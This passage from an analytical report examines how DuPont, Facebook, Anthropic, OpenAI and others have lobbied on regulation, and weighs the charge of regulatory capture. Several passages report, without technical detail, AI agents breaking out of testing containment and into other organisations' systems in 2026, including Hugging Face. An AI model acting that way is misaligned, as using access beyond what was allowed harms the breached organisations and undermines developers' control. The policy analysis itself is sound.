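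DuPont's decision in March 1988 is harder to explain by profit. Early that month its chief executive told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts beyond those in the treaty. On 15 March a NASA-led panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The evidence had changed in those three weeks without any change in the market for substitutes. DuPont may have acted from conscience or from fear of blame and lawsuits, and its promise from the 1970s would have made it embarrassing to refuse.

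DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which supplied only about 2% of its revenue. It was not guaranteed to win the market for substitutes, because Britain's ICI was developing the same ones. The selfish motives that best fit the 1986 decision are binding foreign rivals and heading off a US-only rule. Both help explain why DuPont asked for a treaty rather than a stricter American law.

### Facebook and internet regulation

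In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg called in the *Washington Post* for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of users' data between services. A year earlier the public had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. California had since passed a strict privacy law, due to take effect in January 2020, and federal regulators were investigating Facebook.

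The timing suggests that Facebook wanted to head off harsher and conflicting rules. In early 2018, before the scandal, it gave $200,000 to a campaign against a privacy measure in California. By 2019 it could no longer expect to avoid regulation, and Zuckerberg asked for a common framework based on Europe's privacy law, which Facebook already had to obey. He also wrote that companies like his should not make so many decisions about speech on their own. Clear rules would have let Facebook share the blame for removing a post or leaving it up.

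Europe's privacy law also provides evidence about rivals' costs. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside technology services, such as advertising trackers. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites cut their use of these services by 15% for European users. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so the relative shares of Facebook and Google rose. Most of the overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, from which Facebook earned nearly all its revenue.

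Zuckerberg's proposal to Congress in March 2021 had a similar bias. US law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. He suggested that platforms keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing illegal content. Facebook had already spent billions of dollars on such systems. He added that the standard could depend on a platform's size, which would have spared small companies but not mid-sized competitors.

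Facebook was less willing to accept rules it had not helped to shape. In 2020 it published its own proposals for regulating online content just before the European Commission set out its digital plans, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, rejected Facebook's proposals as inadequate. Since 2023 its parent company, Meta, has asked for laws requiring app stores to get parents' approval when teenagers download apps. Apple and Google run the main app stores, so they would have to do most of the work and take some of the blame when a child downloaded an app without approval. Parents might still find one check at the app store more convenient than a separate check in every app.

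## What developers have asked of lawmakers, and the charge of regulatory capture

AI developers have asked for regulation, as Facebook did before them. Since 2023, legislators have written bills that these developers could support, oppose or try to change.

### From licences to speed limits

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent audits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, asked for audits only above a high capability threshold, so that smaller companies and open-source projects could work without them. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the strictest category in the EU's AI law.

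Altman had stopped supporting licensing by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI was by then proposing that any federal requirements be entirely voluntary (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*). On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Later that month Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that developers should act without waiting for a law, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

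Each position suited the politics of its time. Congress was looking for ideas in 2023, a new administration wanted less regulation in 2025, and after the break-in OpenAI needed to show that it took safety seriously. Altman may also have changed his mind as the technology changed. Either way, OpenAI's requests in one year have been a poor predictor of its position two years later.

Anthropic's public requests have become stricter. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too unclear to write well-targeted rules, so the company asked for transparency instead. By June he thought it was time for binding rules, and he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass official safety tests. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated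 research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. It would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

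In his November essay, Amodei extended the request from finished models to their development. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either activity, Diario TI reported. This would fill a serious gap, because the break-ins of 2026 all happened during testing. Amodei also wants a qualified agency to set capability levels that developers could not exceed without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposed no figures.

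OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. The post does not mention legislation, a regulator or penalties, so Amodei's outline is much closer to something Congress could pass.

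Some legislators want to go further than either company. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a ban or a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

### What the companies did when bills appeared

California's SB 1047 (2024) was the first major state bill on catastrophic AI risks. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amodei describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency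 laws of the same kind.

In 2025 Congress also considered an extreme form of preemption, a ten-year ban on most state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The *Financial Times* had reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing for the ban. Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* (2025) listed OpenAI among the supporters of a consistent national approach.

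In the table, a dash means that no position is listed.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Sought amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, California (law, 2025) | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | – | Called it a positive step after it passed |
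| RAISE Act, New York (law, 2025) | Criticised an early version, later supported it | Supported it when the governor signed | – | – |
| SB 315, Illinois (passed 2026) | Supported | – | – | – |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (rejected 2025) | Opposed | Favoured one national approach | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |

Anthropic did much to shape SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to prevent the attorney general from suing developers before any harm had occurred. The legislators removed the agency and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. The amendments made the bill easier for every large developer to comply with, so it seems unlikely that Anthropic was trying to burden its rivals. It may have wanted lighter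 duties for itself, or thought detailed rules were premature.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both resigned from the company, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied only to the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

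Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company would have preferred a federal law but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The law required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and risk reports. The endorsement is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and a wish to make rivals publish the same kinds of documents.

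Anthropic's record on the RAISE Act is less consistent than Amodei implies in his June essay, where he counts the act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. In June 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark had criticised the bill as too broad and warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support that December, after the governor had brought the text closer to California's law.

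The two companies disagreed most clearly over liability. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. Under the bill, a developer that had published safety reports would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI's support is what one would expect from a company that wants rules partly as protection from lawsuits.

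California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, also linked safety rules to liability. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and the original version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Amodei's June essay also allows for private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. But in November he wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

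### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its essays. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that the company had been privately showing the bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, and no other federal agency could have suspended a model.

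The bill would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explained. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who had read the draft. Nathan Calvin argued that the bill would leave the public less protected from catastrophe than existing law. By his reading, states could no longer enforce laws or court orders that suspended a model, and a federal court would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. The limit on states mattered in practice because eight of them were suing OpenAI at the time, asking for an order to stop its testing of advanced models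 until it had adequate safeguards.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, compared the draft with Anthropic's own framework, which said that Congress should override state law only with rules at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. Bores thought the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's standard it should not override state law.

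Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, because the draft gave officials almost no power to write further rules and less power to stop a model in an emergency. It was better on auditors' access to information, but it did not require the government to license the auditors. Bullock expected them to compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

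Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns, and feared that a weak law would prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later. Brennan and colleagues had already warned in June 2025, when Amodei publicly opposed the ban on state laws, that the industry might write a mild federal standard, based on disclosure, that stopped states from doing more.

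Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill unless it restricted other regulation. He said Anthropic would revise the draft to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that, unlike many earlier proposals, the draft let a court stop a model's internal use.

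Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion by saying they came from California law. They did, but California uses those figures to define the risks that developers must assess and report, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could intervene. Mowshowitz objected that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the thresholds. According to Cimino, the draft would still have required OpenAI to report such an incident, because it covered models that broke containment and got into outside systems.

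Anthropic also had a less commercial reason to limit the government's power. Earlier in 2026 the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and restricted two of Anthropic's models with export controls. Bullock acknowledged that the powers the draft weakened were the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. A court hearing would protect other developers from such abuse too, but it could delay the response to a dangerous model. Anthropic's fear of the government also doesn't explain why the draft restricted the states.

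On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported the promised changes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei took a stricter position on most of the disputed points.

| | June framework and essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | Release of a model with unacceptable risks | Release or internal use, if a judge agreed that the danger was imminent | Training, release or internal use with unacceptable risks |
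| Who would test the models | A government agency or private bodies it authorises | Registered evaluators that developers choose and pay | A government agency or licensed private testers |
| State laws | Remain unless the federal law is at least as strong | Lose their force on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | May be stricter in most areas |
| Limits on pace | None | None | A 60 to 90 day wait and capability thresholds |

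The criticism may have persuaded Anthropic to ask for more, or the company may always have meant the draft as an opening offer. The 3 November election also changed what Anthropic could expect to get. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A mild law that overrode state laws would have been harder to pass in the new Congress, so Anthropic gave up little by no longer asking for one. Amodei has published principles but not a bill, and the October draft differed from Anthropic's principles where the wording mattered most.

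### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Anthropic then spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). According to 정, the *Financial Times* concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to prevent excessive regulation and gain more influence over the rules.

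Some of this lobbying has nothing to do with safety. Mother Jones found that Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote policies that favour data centres. A company can want stricter rules for AI models and looser rules for data centres, so its total lobbying spending is a poor measure of its support for regulation.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the main groups have taken opposing sides. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national policy and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws. It said it raised $125 million that year. Its largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but he was helping to fund opponents of state regulation months before he and Altman signed the November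 post on shared standards.

Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, almost six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of that year. When Anthropic announced the gift, it said the group would oppose overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Eight months later, the company was circulating a draft that many of its allies thought did not meet that condition.

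When Bores ran for Congress in New York, Leading the Future spent heavily against him and a group linked to Public First Action supported him. He later criticized Anthropic's draft, which suggests that this support did not secure his agreement.

Meta put $65 million into its own political groups for the midterms but withdrew $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quotes. That left $40 million, twice Anthropic's gift. Opponents of stricter regulation thus had far more money. But more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. The poll does not show how many of them wanted stricter rules on frontier models rather than fewer data centres near their homes.

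### Testing the capture charge

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people seeking regulatory capture were frightening the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulating developers that can afford many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and keep others out.

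Their argument depends on four claims: that the company exaggerates the danger, that legislators adopt what it asks for, that the rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt the company, and that the public loses as a result.

The claim that developers exaggerate the danger became weaker in 2026, when models from several of them broke into other organisations' systems, though predictions of far worse disasters remain unproven. A company could still exploit a real danger to get rules that favour it, so the charge that developers are doing this needs separate evidence.

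State legislators have often listened to Anthropic. California's legislature made several of the changes it requested to SB 1047, and three states have since passed laws it supported. Anthropic has had much less success with the federal government. Congress has not passed a federal AI law, and the administration punished Anthropic twice in 2026. Regulators captured by Anthropic would probably not have excluded its products from federal agencies.

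The thresholds mostly contradict the claim about start-ups. Under the June framework, a company that trains a very large model is still exempt if it earns $500 million or less from AI and spends $1 billion or less on AI research. Le Pogam's video company would have to grow enormously before the rules applied to it. The research test also partly closes a loophole in laws based on revenue alone, by covering rich laboratories that have nothing to sell. Clark himself objected to the RAISE Act because its fines might hurt small companies, although one can also read this as a large company using small ones to argue for lower fines.

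Amodei has answered such accusations by saying that his proposals favour smaller competitors, and economic theory supports this. In the two-firm model described earlier, a firm gains when only its rival has to pay for safety. A speed limit would also give smaller developers time to catch up, though their advantage would end once they crossed the threshold.

The charge is more convincing when the competitors are other large developers. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company that has none. Amodei's June essay calls for the government to be able to reverse the release of a dangerous model, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Regulators would therefore have to be more certain that a model is safe before they let a company publish its weights than before they let Anthropic sell access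 to Claude. That would burden Anthropic's rivals that publish weights, even if the difference in danger justified it.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow Anthropic's own research by restricting its use of AI, which METR credited with most of that research's recent acceleration. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to choose a rule that slowed its own most productive work, unless it expected a rival to pull ahead. In that case, a wait for everyone could protect its position. Freedom Bunker quoted a reader's joke along these lines, that Google may be achieving recursive self-improvement while Amodei asks the government to stop it. But Amodei had been asking for slower progress since September, before Google released its four new Gemini models.

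Le Pogam's second objection was that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is fair criticism of the November essay's emphasis, but not of Anthropic's proposals as a whole. In June Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the October draft required officials to go to court. Safety advocates complained that the draft protected developers too much.

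Whether the public loses depends on what would happen without the company's proposal. Mandatory testing by outsiders would probably make people safer than no law at all, even if Anthropic profited from it. But the October draft could have left people worse off than the FRONTIER Act and existing state laws would. That draft is the strongest evidence for a charge of capture against Anthropic. It supports the critics' accusation that the company sought rules that were too weak for itself, not Sacks's accusation that it sought rules that were too strict for others.

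OpenAI has drawn less of this criticism, although parts of its record fit the second accusation at least as well. It opposed SB 1047, asked for voluntary federal rules in 2025 and supported a limit on liability in Illinois. Google and Meta lobbied for the ban on state laws. By the standard critics apply to Anthropic's draft, these positions also put the companies' freedom ahead of protecting the public.

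### Capture through weak rules

Accusations of regulatory capture can help a company avoid regulation. The article in Reason argued that Google and Microsoft could afford to comply with 50 sets of state rules while small laboratories could not, and concluded that Congress should block the state laws for ten years. That would have freed the small laboratories from those laws, but also Google and Microsoft, which both wanted the block. Exempting small developers would have met the same objection without freeing the largest ones.

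Companies have also avoided strict rules by supporting weaker ones. In 2019, when campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began claiming to support it, according to Brennan and colleagues. Washington State then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional and did not ban police use.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss) in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in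 10.

The sample was small, and the interviews recorded experts' judgements rather than measuring the effect of lobbying on any law. They also took place before most of the state laws and company proposals discussed here. Even so, they show that the experts' main concern was not the usual accusation against Anthropic, that it wants too much regulation.

ABC News reported that Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from present dangers, including AI that militaries already use to kill people. Anthropic's October draft illustrates her concern. For example, it would not have let the government block a model over fraud. But Anthropic had also acted on some present dangers even when it hurt business, losing government contracts over its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

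In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Abeba Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles by hand for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, which they had identified from earlier research and media reports and grouped into five categories. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and avoidance of existing laws, including those on privacy, copyright and competition. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it.

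These are mostly arguments against regulation, which supports the experts' fear of weak rules or none. But the study counts what journalists reported, so a company that lobbies quietly may hardly appear in it. It also defines capture much more broadly than Stigler did, since it includes breaking copyright law, which a company can do without influencing the people who write or enforce that law. Neither study measured whether a particular AI law favoured the company that asked for it.
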